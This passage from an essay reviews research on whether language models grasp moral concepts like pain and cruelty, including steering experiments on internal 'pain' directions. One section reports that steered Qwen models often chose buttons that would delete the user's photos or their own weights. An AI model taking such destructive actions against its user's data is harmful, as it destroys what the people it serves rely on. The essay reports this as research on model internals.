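| Took a shortcut in a marathon / ran on the course, in order to win | −2.51 / 1.22 | −3.80 / −3.90 |

In the last example, GPT-4o-mini condemned someone for trying to win a marathon by running it.

All four models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's on the original scenarios, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording a scenario moved people's average rating by 2.20 points, but moved GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. Llama's and Centaur's moved by about 1.2 points, so these two models responded to some of the changes, though not always the ones that mattered to people.

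The pony example is the most relevant to pain, because the change of wording makes the lash harmless, yet GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly changed. This is hard to attribute to a lack of experience, since nobody has to be hit with a blade of grass to know that it doesn't hurt, and GPT-4o-mini would presumably answer correctly if asked. It seems to have responded to a familiar sentence about lashing a pony, much as a tired reader might. Schröder and colleagues similarly argue that models can be expected to generalise to text that looks like their training data, but not to text that is similar only in meaning.

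Schröder and colleagues tested models that were already behind the best ones in 2025, and newer models might read more carefully. People's ratings are also not always a reliable standard. People gave a positive rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection instead of across it, perhaps because some of them misread it too. They also disagreed more about most of the reworded scenarios than about the originals, so an average near zero can hide opposite opinions.

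*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) contrasts these findings with a slightly more optimistic result from Lutz and colleagues, who found that with careful prompts, some models could approximate the spread of people's answers in a range of social science tasks. This doesn't answer Schröder and colleagues, because a model could reproduce the spread of answers to familiar questions and still overlook the blade of grass.

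Researchers can also make the opposite kind of change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes personal disputes from an online forum, rewritten so that the moral conflict stays the same. Some versions change a trivial detail or tell the story in the third person, and others add a remark meant to shift the blame. A model that understood the dispute should give the same verdict on every version. But a model that kept its first verdict whatever changed would also pass, so this test is most informative alongside one like Schröder's, which such a model would fail.

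### Right answers and the reasons for them

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. GPT-4o-mini performed well when it condemned whipping the pony. But its answer about the grass suggests that it wasn't responding to the pony's pain, so it seems to lack moral competence in this case.

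An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, uses the example of deciding who should get an organ transplant. A model might judge many ordinary cases well but misjudge a patient with unusual circumstances. If it had judged the ordinary cases for good reasons, there would be more reason to trust it with the unusual one.

Moral competence is difficult to test, partly because a model can imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. They recommend combining tests that try to show that the model lacks competence with tests that look for positive signs of it. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also doubt, in *Beyond Verdicts*, that existing tests assess moral reasoning well enough. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define moral competence differently in *Discerning What Matters*, as the ability to act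 in accordance with moral principles, which doesn't explicitly require acting for the right reasons.

Competence in Haas's sense doesn't obviously require feelings. To judge the pony case for the right reason, someone has to notice that grass is harmless and give a milder verdict because of it, and a person born unable to feel pain could do both.

A model can also give the same verdict as people while explaining the act differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who knows of fraudulent billing and either says nothing or reports it. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742 members) rated the doctor's character and motives. Both the people and the models rated the doctor more favorably for reporting the fraud.

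In the smaller group, people thought that the doctor who reported it was no more eager to help others than the one who said nothing, and they suspected the reporting doctor of more hostility towards a colleague. All five models rated the doctor who reported it as more eager to help, but their ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently. In four of the models, high ratings of hostility were also less closely linked to low ratings of the doctor's character than in people.

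People might learn to suspect the doctor's motives by watching a colleague settle a score with a complaint, but they could also learn this from novels and newspapers. Wu and Dreher don't claim to know why the models are more charitable, but suggest that their training data, later training or use of rating scales could be responsible. It also isn't clear that people's suspicions are better founded than the models' charity.

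They cite an earlier study by Grizzard and colleagues, in which a model's average ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's. Yet the model's ratings differed from people's on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. A correlation can be high despite such differences, so a figure like Dillion's 0.95 can make a model's judgements look more human than they are.

### Models that can see

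Someone might argue that pictures supply what text lacks. A multimodal model has learned from photographs of wounds, tears and clenched fists, so it connects the word "pain" to something besides other words. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover such a model.

Results from recent models, however, suggest that pictures don't help much with abstract words. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all accept pictures, but when Chlapanis and colleagues asked what came to mind, these models matched people less well on inner states than Llama 3.1 70B, which had learned only from text.

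Older evidence is consistent with this. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pezzelle, Takmaz and Fernández, who found that training on pictures brought models closer to people's judgements about pairs of concrete words but hardly helped with abstract ones.

Chlapanis and colleagues tested a text model, Qwen3, and its multimodal relative, Qwen3-VL, in two sizes, which allows a rough check on whether pictures help. On the average that includes morality and emotion, the larger text model scored 0.72 and the larger multimodal model 0.69, while the two smaller models scored almost the same. When the models named what came to mind, the text models scored about 0.40 on inner states and the multimodal models about 0.25. The models may differ in other ways, so pictures might not have caused the drop, but there is no sign that they helped.

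*Grounded Concreteness* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 text models with matching Llama 3.2 models that were also trained on pictures. Both received only text during the test, so any benefit from pictures had to come from training. The models trained on pictures rated the concreteness of words more like people do, and their advantage was largest on the most concrete words.

A picture can even make a model's answer worse. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), models rated how concrete words were and how easily they brought an image to mind. Real photographs often helped with concrete words but often made ratings of abstract words less accurate. For abstract words, every multimodal model did better with no picture, or with a blank white one, than with photographs matched to the word. A photograph may make a model focus too much on visible details, such as the furniture in a courtroom when the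 word is "justice".

*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) instead introduced pictures before training a small language model. It gave each word, even "the" and "every", a starting point based on the scenes whose captions contained it. The model kept this visual information throughout training, but it didn't do consistently better on abstract words, except on questions about number. The tests mostly concerned grammar, so they could have missed other benefits.

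Models trained only on images seem to find only a little structure in abstract words. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that such models group sets of pictures for abstract nouns in a way that matches the nouns' meanings better than chance. But the groupings are unstable, and simple image statistics largely explain why the models represent pictures for abstract and concrete words differently.

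*Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) describes an attempt to predict activity in the brain's language areas from pictures that software had made to illustrate sentences. Many of the image models failed on more abstract sentences, but their predictions remained reasonably competitive overall. This is some evidence that a picture can convey part of what an abstract sentence means. But the software made each picture from the sentence, so some of that meaning came from language.

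### Photographs of cruelty and unfairness

Most of these studies concern abstract words in general, but pictures could help a model learn "cruel" more than "theory", because cruelty often has visible effects. For example, a picture of a boy pulling the legs off a spider shows something that people call cruel.

However, a photograph of a man holding a needle to a crying child's arm could show a torturer or a nurse. The viewer needs to know what the man is trying to do and whether he cares that it hurts. The room and his uniform may offer clues, but often the caption answers the question, in which case the model is again learning from words. A father refusing to speak to his son would be even harder to show in a photograph.

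Pictures look more useful for judging how much something hurts. The patients born without pain had trouble judging how much accidents hurt when they couldn't see a face. A model trained on enough videos of accidents could learn which falls people get up from and which leave them screaming. It might then correctly judge how much a fall hurts without seeing the victim's face. Text rarely describes falls in such detail, so the videos would improve the model's mastery of "pain", and indirectly of "cruel".

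Pictures can't be necessary for learning "cruel", because people born blind learn the word without having seen a wound or a tearful face, just as they learn a good deal about colour. They can hear someone cry, though, and a recording of a cry might help a model as much as a photograph would.

Pictures help less with "unfair". A photograph of two children with trays of treats can show that the girl has four and the boy has one. Number may have been the exception in "Augustinian BabyLM" because anyone can see how many things are in a picture. But the photograph shows only that the shares are unequal, not whether the girl did all the work or the boy has already eaten three of his treats. A video could show him eating them, but perhaps not a promise the children made yesterday, unless the model could understand what they said.

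The multimodal reply therefore works best as an answer to the symbol grounding problem. If photographs and videos connect words like "wound", "tear" and "scream" to what they are about, a learner could then learn many other words from definitions, as Harnad thinks people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière would object that a photograph is only one more representation. The reply also wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks that a learner must have suffered. The woman in Kahane's argument who has never felt pain could have looked at many burns before burning her own hand. If she still learns something when she burns it, a model can't learn that from pictures either.

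## Representations of pain and harm inside text-trained models

GPT-4o-mini gave someone who lashed a pony with a blade of grass about as harsh a moral rating as someone who used a whip. The ratings don't show whether the model failed to represent that grass is harmless, or represented it without this affecting the rating. Researchers can sometimes investigate such questions by examining a model's internal activity, if its developer has released the weights. Several groups have searched inside models with released weights for something that corresponds to pain, emotion or moral concern.

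### How to find a direction

A model revises each token's vector in a series of steps, called layers. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations there. To look for a concept such as pain, researchers give the model one set of sentences about pain, P, and another set without it, C. Then they subtract one average from the other:

v = (average of h(s) for s in P) − (average of h(s) for s in C)

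Here h(s) stands for the model's activations when it reads sentence s, and v is the direction for pain.

Suppose activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands. If the pain sentences averaged (3, 1) and the control sentences averaged (1, 1), the direction from control to pain would be (2, 0), which runs along the first number. Researchers score a new sentence by measuring how far its activations lie along this direction. A sentence at (2.8, 5) would score 2.8, close to the pain average of 3, and the 5 would not affect the score.

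A high score doesn't show that the model uses the direction. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, researchers may be able to decode a feature that plays no part in the model's predictions. Such a feature would be like the hues of the neurons in Williams's example, which might mirror something outside the head without affecting anything inside it.

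Steering is a way to check. While the model runs, researchers replace its activations h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. If the output changes as expected, and a random direction of the same length has less effect, then activity along v can probably influence what the model does. But *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites an objection by Wang and Veitch, who deny that a successful edit at some place in a model is evidence that the concept is located there. A passenger can make a car swerve by grabbing the steering wheel, but the driver's plans aren't in the wheel.

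### Pain and its neighbours

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction for pain in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion weights. Eleven were base models, and most of the 25 had learned only from text. The researchers count grief and humiliation as pain, so their subject is close to what people ordinarily call suffering.

The researchers used 200 sentences, half of them about pain. These described bodily pain, grief and loss, humiliation and exclusion, being forced to act against one's values, and sustained confusion or repeated failure. The other half were controls. Some had something in common with pain, describing fear, anger or disgust, bad events in the world, or harmless sensations such as the feel of a weighted blanket. The rest were neutral, like "The train enters the station." The researchers wrote one version of the set to a strict template and another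 in freer language. They also removed from each direction the patterns that accounted for half of the variation among the control sentences, since those patterns probably had little to do with pain.

The researchers measured how well the direction separated pain sentences from control sentences using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control sentence. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Across the models, the AUC was between 0.93 and 1.00 on the freer sentences and between 0.87 and 0.98 on the template sentences. Scores were almost as high on sentences that the researchers had held back when they built the direction. Base models did about as well as models with further training, and small models about as well as large ones. Models therefore seem to acquire the direction while learning to predict text, before any training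 that rewards sympathetic responses.

However, a much simpler method achieves most of this performance. Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the procedure with four older sets of word vectors, which give each word a single fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. They represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, which ignores word order. This still gave an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on the freer sentences. A high AUC may therefore reflect little more than the different words people use when they write about pain.

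In the language models, the directions from the template sentences and the freer sentences were fairly similar, with an average cosine of 0.61 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For the word vectors, the cosine was between 0.14 and 0.30. So the language models captured something common to the two ways of writing about pain that the word vectors mostly lacked.

It is less clear how much the direction represents pain specifically rather than badness in general. Its cosine with the direction for fear was 0.12, and with the direction for negative emotion 0.21. But the researchers had built it by subtracting sentences about fear and anger, which lowers these figures. When they compared every kind of sentence with neutral ones instead, the figures rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Pain therefore overlaps considerably with other bad states in these models, as it presumably does in people,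 and the part specific to pain appears only after researchers remove what is shared.

### Injuries that don't hurt

A direction that separates pain from fear might still represent injury rather than pain, since people usually write about pain and injury together. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore wrote sentences that described painful situations but said the person felt no pain. For example, a surgeon's incision would normally hurt, but a patient under anaesthetic may feel nothing.

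Ordinary pain sentences scored about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above the average, while the numb sentences scored from about 0.4 below it to 0.3 above it. In every model, the numb sentences scored below the pain sentences but above every other kind of control, so the direction partly reflects injury as well as pain. When models completed the numb sentences, they tended to write "nothing" instead of "pain", but "pain" was still about fifty times more probable than after an ordinary control sentence.

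This is some of the study's best evidence that the models have a concept of pain. It is also relevant to mastery, because using the word well requires distinguishing injuries that hurt from injuries that don't. But this test was easier than the one with the pony, because the numb sentences stated that there was no pain, while the pony sentence didn't state that grass is harmless. A sentence about a man who steps on a nail with his artificial foot would be a better test, because the reader has to work out that the nail didn't hurt him.

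### Distress without a body

To test how the direction affects what models write, Tagliabue and colleagues steered all 25 models as they continued 50 dull prompts that ended with "I feel:", such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. Without steering, the models wrote nothing distressed. With weak steering they wrote about being trapped or suffocating, and with stronger steering they called themselves worthless, unloved or a failure. At the highest strength most produced repetition or nonsense. These changes came in much the same order in every model, though some models became incoherent at lower strengths than others.

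They almost never mentioned a body, even when the researchers steered with the direction from the template sentences, which was linked to words such as "burning" and "excruciating". Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that physical pain may matter less in the training data, or that representing it may be less useful to a system with no body to protect. The choice of sentences may also have contributed, since four of the five kinds of pain sentence weren't about bodily pain. An insult seems to be the central case of pain for these models, whereas the girl whose cousin twists her arm starts with a sore arm and may only later learn to call an insult painful.

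A steered model's writing "I am a failure" doesn't show that it feels like a failure. The direction makes words about suffering more likely, and the prompt ends by inviting the model to name a feeling. The researchers say steering may make the model play a character who is in pain. They don't claim that the model feels pain, and nothing else in the study would show that it does.

### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

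People can think about anyone's pain but feel only their own, so Tagliabue and colleagues asked whether the direction was more active when a conversation was unpleasant for the model than when the user was suffering. They wrote 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted the model, kept rejecting its work or tried to make it doubt its own judgement. In others, the user was bereaved, abused or in physical pain. The rest were harmless exchanges, such as small talk and factual questions.

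On average, conversations with harm aimed at the model scored +0.43 on the pain direction, those with a suffering user scored −0.60, and harmless ones scored −0.35. Harm aimed at the model scored higher than the user's suffering in all 25 models. On the directions for fear and negative emotion, the user's suffering scored higher.

The wording explains only part of this. When the researchers changed insults such as "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", so that users were insulting themselves, the scores still rose above those for harmless conversations, but only by about half as much. The word vectors fell far short of reproducing the gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering, and one set reversed it.

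Users with a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone produced the lowest scores, well below small talk. The gap is slight evidence that models have something like pain, but it is harder to reconcile with their having the concept of pain. That concept has to cover the pain of others, or the girl could never have used "cruel" for what a boy did to a spider. So the direction can't be the whole of a model's concept of pain.

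The low scores may be due to the researchers reading the activations just as the model was about to reply, since a good reply to a man with a kidney stone doesn't express pain. With simple third-person sentences instead of conversations, the direction still separated other people's pain from the controls, with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98, although those sentences scored lower than first-person ones.

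The researchers also swapped the roles, reading the activations as the user was about to reply, and the scores were then higher for harm to the user. Telling the model that it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot made little difference. The gap in scores shrank most when the conversation was presented as a scene between two characters in a book, so that neither character was the next speaker. The direction may therefore track whether whoever speaks next has just been hurt, which would help the model predict dialogue. Tagliabue and colleagues say that their results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

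### The steered model and the family photographs

Pain makes people and animals try to escape it, sometimes in ways that harm others. To test whether steered models do the same, Tagliabue and colleagues gave three Qwen 2.5 models a choice between two buttons. They had first trained the models to stop replying that an AI can't feel pain, because the larger ones otherwise hardly engaged with the task.

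Without steering, the two larger models almost never pressed a button that would hurt someone. With the pain direction added, they often did. These are some results for the model with 32 billion weights, as the percentage of first choices for the harmful button:

| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos / do nothing | 0 | 13 | 59 | 75 |
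| Delete the user's photos / turn on a lamp | 0 | 8 | 10 | 83 |
| Delete the user's photos / delete their spam | 0 | 19 | 61 | 94 |
| Delete the model's own weights / turn on a lamp | 1 | 15 | 36 | 88 |

None of these buttons offered the model any relief. When the researchers said the photo button "relieves your pain" but deletes the photos, the steered model pressed it less often, 55 per cent of the time instead of 75. When a button relieved pain without harming anyone, the steered model pressed it in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 86 per cent without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering disrupted the model's avoidance of harm and didn't make it seek relief. Other researchers who repeated the experiment agreed.

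The steered model was asked which of the two buttons would be better to press, and separately which would be worse. On 52 per cent of the prompts it named the harmful button both times, so it didn't exactly prefer harm either. It still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so it wasn't confused about everything. The direction may have drawn it towards whichever description was more closely associated with suffering, regardless of the question. If so, the direction is connected to how the model handles harm, but more crudely than a judgement about harm would be.

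This result matters for the claim that the direction is part of a concept. Someone who understands pain can treat "this would hurt her" as a reason not to do something, but adding the pain direction had nearly the opposite effect. The comparison is not quite fair, because steering is more like sudden agony than a thought about someone else's pain, and a person in agony may stop caring about photographs. In that case, the result is evidence of how a pain-like state affects behaviour, but little evidence of how a model uses its concept of pain when it judges an act.

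Two other findings suggest that the direction may matter less when nobody is using it to steer the model. In 140 conversations where a user insulted or dismissed the model, which normally raises the score on the pain direction, the model never chose the button that deleted the photos. The researchers also removed the direction from each model and tested the model on the conversations that had scored highest for pain. Twenty-four of the 25 models replied much as they had before. Tagliabue and colleagues note that the models had shown no distress in these conversations before, so removing the direction had little to change. A more informative test for moral concepts would be to remove the direction and ask the model which of several new acts are cruel.

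### From knowing what is bad to avoiding it

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, studied a broader direction that separates good states from bad ones. They built it from passages about good states, such as contentment and relief, and bad states, such as distress and dread. Berg also worked on "The Pain Axis", so the two studies are not independent.

Each model described visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Berg and Kaiser then had it reprocess the whole conversation, adding the good or the bad direction only while it processed the visits to one zone. They switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. The words were the same in every condition, so the steering could affect the choice only through the record that a model keeps of its earlier processing. In five of the seven models, the choice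 shifted towards a zone paired with the good direction and away from one paired with the bad direction.

They ran a version of the experiment on one model, OLMo 2, at successive stages of its training. The base model already had nearly the same direction for good and bad as the finished model, but the direction hardly affected its choices. This effect appeared mainly when developers trained the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. So a model can learn from text to distinguish good states from bad ones but hardly use the distinction when it chooses. This fits the view that knowing suffering is bad is separate from caring about it, as the prisoners with psychopathy also suggest.

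It is not obvious that the finished model acquired concern, though. Steering affected the model's own choice about as much when the passages described visits by someone called Maya as when they described visits that were supposedly the model's own. It also affected the model's prediction of which zone Sam would choose, though Sam had never been to either. Berg and Kaiser think the steering mainly marks the zone itself as good or bad. If so, the model would be like someone who avoids a restaurant because of a bad review rather than a bad meal there.

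They also gave OLMo 2 a tool that removed the steering, without telling it what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under the strongest bad direction and about 7 per cent under random ones. When Tagliabue and colleagues tried the same procedure with the pain direction, the model used the tool on only 2 to 5 per cent of turns, less often than under random directions. Only the direction for badness in general therefore produced the avoidance one would expect of pain. This is a reason to be careful about naming a direction after the sentences used to find it.

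### Joy, dread and other emotions

Models also distinguish among many emotions. Wu, Wang and colleagues studied 26 of them in a Google model and a Meta model, in English and Chinese (*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, 2025). They used software that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, and collected the features that became active for words such as "joy" and "joyful".

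When they arranged about 9,000 English words by these features, the arrangement followed how pleasant and exciting people find the words. They had used the emotion labels to help make the arrangement, which may explain some of the order, since words labelled "joy" are nearly all more pleasant than words labelled "fear". But the features also predicted people's ratings of words, and adding the features for an emotion gave the model's writing that emotional tone. These results support the finding that GPT-3.5 could rate the pleasantness of thousands of words about as well as people do, and suggest that such ratings draw on organised internal structure.

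The best-known study of this kind, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Berg and Kaiser, it identified internal representations of emotion concepts and found that they predict and causally influence the model's preferences and other behaviour. An influence on preferences goes further than tone, because a writer can adopt a gloomy tone without making different choices. The finding is relevant to whether a model possesses the concepts, and perhaps to what disposes it to act well or badly. It is weaker evidence about learning from text, since Claude can also process pictures and Anthropic trained it further after the base model. An emotion concept that influences behaviour also need not involve a felt emotion.

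### Care, fairness and the other foundations

Pain and emotion are only part of morality. Yu and colleagues looked for directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in seven base models and their seven further-trained versions. They used about 200 short scenes for each concept. In one care scene, a man rolls his eyes and says that a passer-by looks pathetic. For comparison, they used scenes in which someone only breaks a social convention, which makes the test similar to the one Turiel devised for children.

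The researchers then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern and that had not been used to build the directions. In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed significant separation. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure emerges when a model learns to predict text, and that later training only alters it. Later training made care more distinct in one Llama model, but made all five foundations less distinct in one Qwen model.

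The separation was modest. Yu and colleagues report an AUC above 0.55 in every case, and 0.55 is only slightly better than guessing. They also report results from the layer where each direction worked best, which makes the results look somewhat stronger. But the test was much harder than the one for pain, because the directions came from tidy one-sentence scenes and the posts followed no set format. A direction that still works a little under those conditions has probably captured something more general than the style of the scenes.

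Adding a direction also changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations, the score for the relevant foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. This doesn't show that a model steered towards care would be better at noticing that a new act hurts someone, which mastery would require.

Yu and colleagues take the separate directions to support moral pluralism over the view that moral judgements reduce to harm. This seems premature, because the method picks out whatever distinguishes one set of scenes from another. It could find a direction for loyalty even if people condemn disloyalty because of the harm it does. Its results also depend on the comparison sentences, which changed whether the cosines made pain and fear look nearly unrelated or quite similar. They list as a limitation that it is unclear how the structure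 they found relates to the harm-based theory.

They also broke the directions into smaller features. In a Llama model, some features for care separated physical suffering from emotional distress, as a person might. But a feature they linked to care in a Qwen model was active for descriptions of healthy, low-calorie food, and one they linked to fairness in the Llama model was active for discussions of the strength of a study's evidence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's internal structure may not match familiar human concepts, and the last two features are plausible examples.

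### Whether a map of pain is a concept of pain

A sceptic can accept all these findings and say they describe how people write about pain. Writers use different words for a burn that hurts and a burn under anaesthetic, so a system that predicts their words will learn to treat the two differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that structured internal representations don't settle whether a system understands anything. It adds, much as Newman and Williams did, that matching the world isn't enough to represent it, because different models may have similar internal structure without being sensitive to the same property.

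Someone who thinks a model can learn the concept of pain from text can argue that people also learn much of what they know about pain from how others talk. On an inferential-role theory, possessing the concept may consist of having a state that becomes active for pain but not for mere injury, and that affects what its owner says and does. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports part of this argument. It reports that learning to predict language can by itself produce conceptual representations like those of humans, though most of the concepts it tested were of objects.

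An experiment with the board game Othello also supports the defender. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes how Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, the model's behaviour changed. The representation was more than a map of how people write down Othello moves, because it captured the state of the board that made the moves legal.

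The moves of an Othello game determine where every piece is, but what people write about pain may leave out how it feels. If it does, a model could not recover how pain feels, however well it predicted text. It could still represent the causes and effects of pain, as the Othello model represents the board, and most moral judgements about pain depend on such facts.

The dispute therefore seems to depend on which of the five claims about experience someone has in mind. None of these studies can show that a model's states refer to pain, because a model trained on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English* would have exactly the same directions. The defender has the better case about possession, at least on theories that explain concepts by their roles, although the pain direction is at most part of the concept. There is less evidence for mastery, since nobody has yet shown that a model uses such a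 direction to judge whether an unfamiliar act is cruel.

Researchers could use the pony example to test whether a model's moral judgments depend on its representation of pain. They could take a model that gives the whip and the blade of grass different ratings, and check whether the pain direction is more active when it reads about the whip. They could then reduce that activity and see whether the model condemns the whipping less while its ratings of a broken promise stay the same. If both happened, the sceptic could still say that the model has only learned how people write about whips, but would have to explain why weakening its representation of the pony's pain makes its verdict milder. The model would be treating pain as a reason, which it could do without having felt pain.

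## Machines given a state to protect or trained on human approval

A language model that condemns a man for whipping his pony has nothing of its own at risk. Some researchers think text can't supply such a stake, and they propose building machines that can be harmed. Others think models may already get what they need from training on human approval, because the people who rate a model's answers react to harm.

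### A machine with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, complained that people who build intelligent machines usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals. A living thing has at least one goal of its own, to stay alive. It does this through homeostasis, keeping things like its temperature within the range it can survive. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mind's expression of how the body is doing. They suggested that, under certain conditions, a machine that had to keep itself in working order might acquire something like feelings and so come to care about what it did.

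The usual way to build such a machine is with reinforcement learning. A program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. In the version that Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed, rewards come from meeting needs. The program has an internal variable, such as an energy level, and a set point where that variable should be. Its drive, D, measures how far the variable is from the set point, and the reward for an action is

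reward = β × (D before the action − D after it)

where β is a scaling constant. Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking such rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable.

As an invented example, suppose a robot's battery should be at 10 units, D is the square of the distance from 10, and β is 1. At 6 units, D is 16. If the robot charges to 8 units, D falls to 4 and the reward is 12. Charging from 8 to 10 earns 4, and charging from 10 to 12 earns −4. The reward for adding the same two units falls as the battery's starting charge rises.

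### Pain as the root of empathy

In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, the roboticist Minoru Asada (2019) proposed giving a robot an artificial nervous system that registers both where something hurts and how unpleasant it is. The robot would first learn to ease its own pain, for instance by rubbing the sore place. It would then develop a counterpart of the mirror neuron system, brain cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. When the robot saw someone get hurt, it would recall a similar experience of its own, share the unpleasantness, and act to reduce the other's pain. Asada thinks a rudimentary morality could emerge this way.

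He and his colleagues had built only a soft touch sensor that could tell a rub from a hammer blow by how sharply the force rose. He said the part about moral behaviour was, for the time being, "a story of fantasy". In the abstract of a later talk, *Robot pain is a key component for the artificial conscious mind* (2023), he phrased several of the steps as questions.

A sensor that detects a hammer blow doesn't yet feel pain, and the later steps toward empathy are doubtful too. People born unable to feel pain can empathize with others, while people with psychopathy feel pain but show little concern when others are hurt. So artificial pain seems neither necessary nor sufficient for empathy. It might still help a robot judge what hurts people, as long as the robot's pains resembled ours. Otherwise, a robot that had learned to relieve its own pain by rubbing the sore spot might try to rub a child's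 burn.

### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Kingson Man later tested whether programs that protect an internal state would also help each other. They based their simplest simulation on capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. One agent, the possessor, has food. At each step it can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores its partner's. The partner cannot act. Each agent has a 10 per cent chance per step of running low, and the run ends if either stays low for ten steps in a row.

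Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- none: the possessor has only its own energy to protect and can't see its partner's;
- cognitive empathy: it can also see its partner's energy;
- affective empathy: it can't see its partner's energy, but half of its partner's drive counts as its own;
- full empathy: it can see its partner's energy, and half of its partner's drive counts as its own.

In the last two conditions, the possessor's drive is

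D = D of the possessor + 0.5 × D of the partner

Possessors that could only see their partner's need hardly ever passed food, and their runs stayed about as short as those of possessors that couldn't see it. When the partner's drive counted as their own, possessors learned to share and both agents survived much longer. Among these, possessors that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while those with full empathy passed it more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

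Suppose, for example, that the invented robot's battery is at 8, its partner's is at 4, and it has one charge worth two units. Using the charge itself earns the robot a reward of 4. Giving it away reduces the partner's drive, D, from 36 to 16, but earns the robot nothing unless the partner's drive counts toward its own. With a weight of 0.5, giving earns 10, so the robot gives the charge away. If its own battery were also at 4, using the charge would earn 20, so the robot would keep it.

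The results were the same in two more demanding simulations. In one, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and an agent whose energy fell too low couldn't move until its partner fed it.

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, had already reported these findings. The newer paper adds experiments in which the possessor has to infer its partner's energy from an "expression", five numbers that stand in for a face. Both agents' expressions depend on their energy in the same way. The possessor learns which of its own expressions go with which energy levels and applies this to its partner. In the row of squares, pairs survived for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average if the possessor had learned this and its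 partner's inferred drive counted as its own. They survived for fewer than 400 when the possessor only saw the expression or the inferred energy.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026), by an independent researcher, repeated the comparison with a much simpler agent, which plans ahead by fixed rules and doesn't learn. An adjustable weight sets how much its partner's distress affects its own internal state. In a one-step choice, the agent switched from eating food to passing it to its partner when the weight reached about 0.91. At a weight of 0.95, sharing left the agent with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

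When Sanyal cut the link between the agents or fed it the wrong information about the partner, the agent stopped helping, though it could still plan and act as before. In a longer task, where the agent had to carry food along a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough to make it help when staying alive used little energy. When staying alive used more energy, the agent didn't help at any weight he tried. So even an agent that shares its partner's distress may not help if conditions are hard enough.

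### A concern that the researchers put in

These results are weaker support than they seem for a difference between knowing about suffering and caring about it, because the agents that could only see their partner's need could hardly have behaved otherwise. Yoshida and Man worked out in advance that eating is always best for a possessor with only its own energy to protect. Sanyal likewise acknowledges that without the link, nothing about the partner could affect his agent's choices, so his study doesn't show that observation can never lead to helping.

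Whether observation is enough depends on what the agent is trying to do. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that aimed to keep its future actions and circumstances as varied as possible. When its picture of its circumstances included a pet, it gave up some of its freedom of action to let the pet move around more. It had no goal of helping the pet and didn't need to share any distress.

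The simulations also count against the idea that a machine will care about others once it has something to lose. Possessors in the "none" condition had as much to lose as the rest, but they let their partners starve. The others shared because the researchers had added the partner's drive to the possessor's own. If a programmer deleted the possessor's own drive from the formula, a possessor with no needs would still have a reason to share. Sanyal points out that his agent gets no separate reward for its partner's welfare, because the partner's distress changes the agent's internal state first, but he still had to build that connection.

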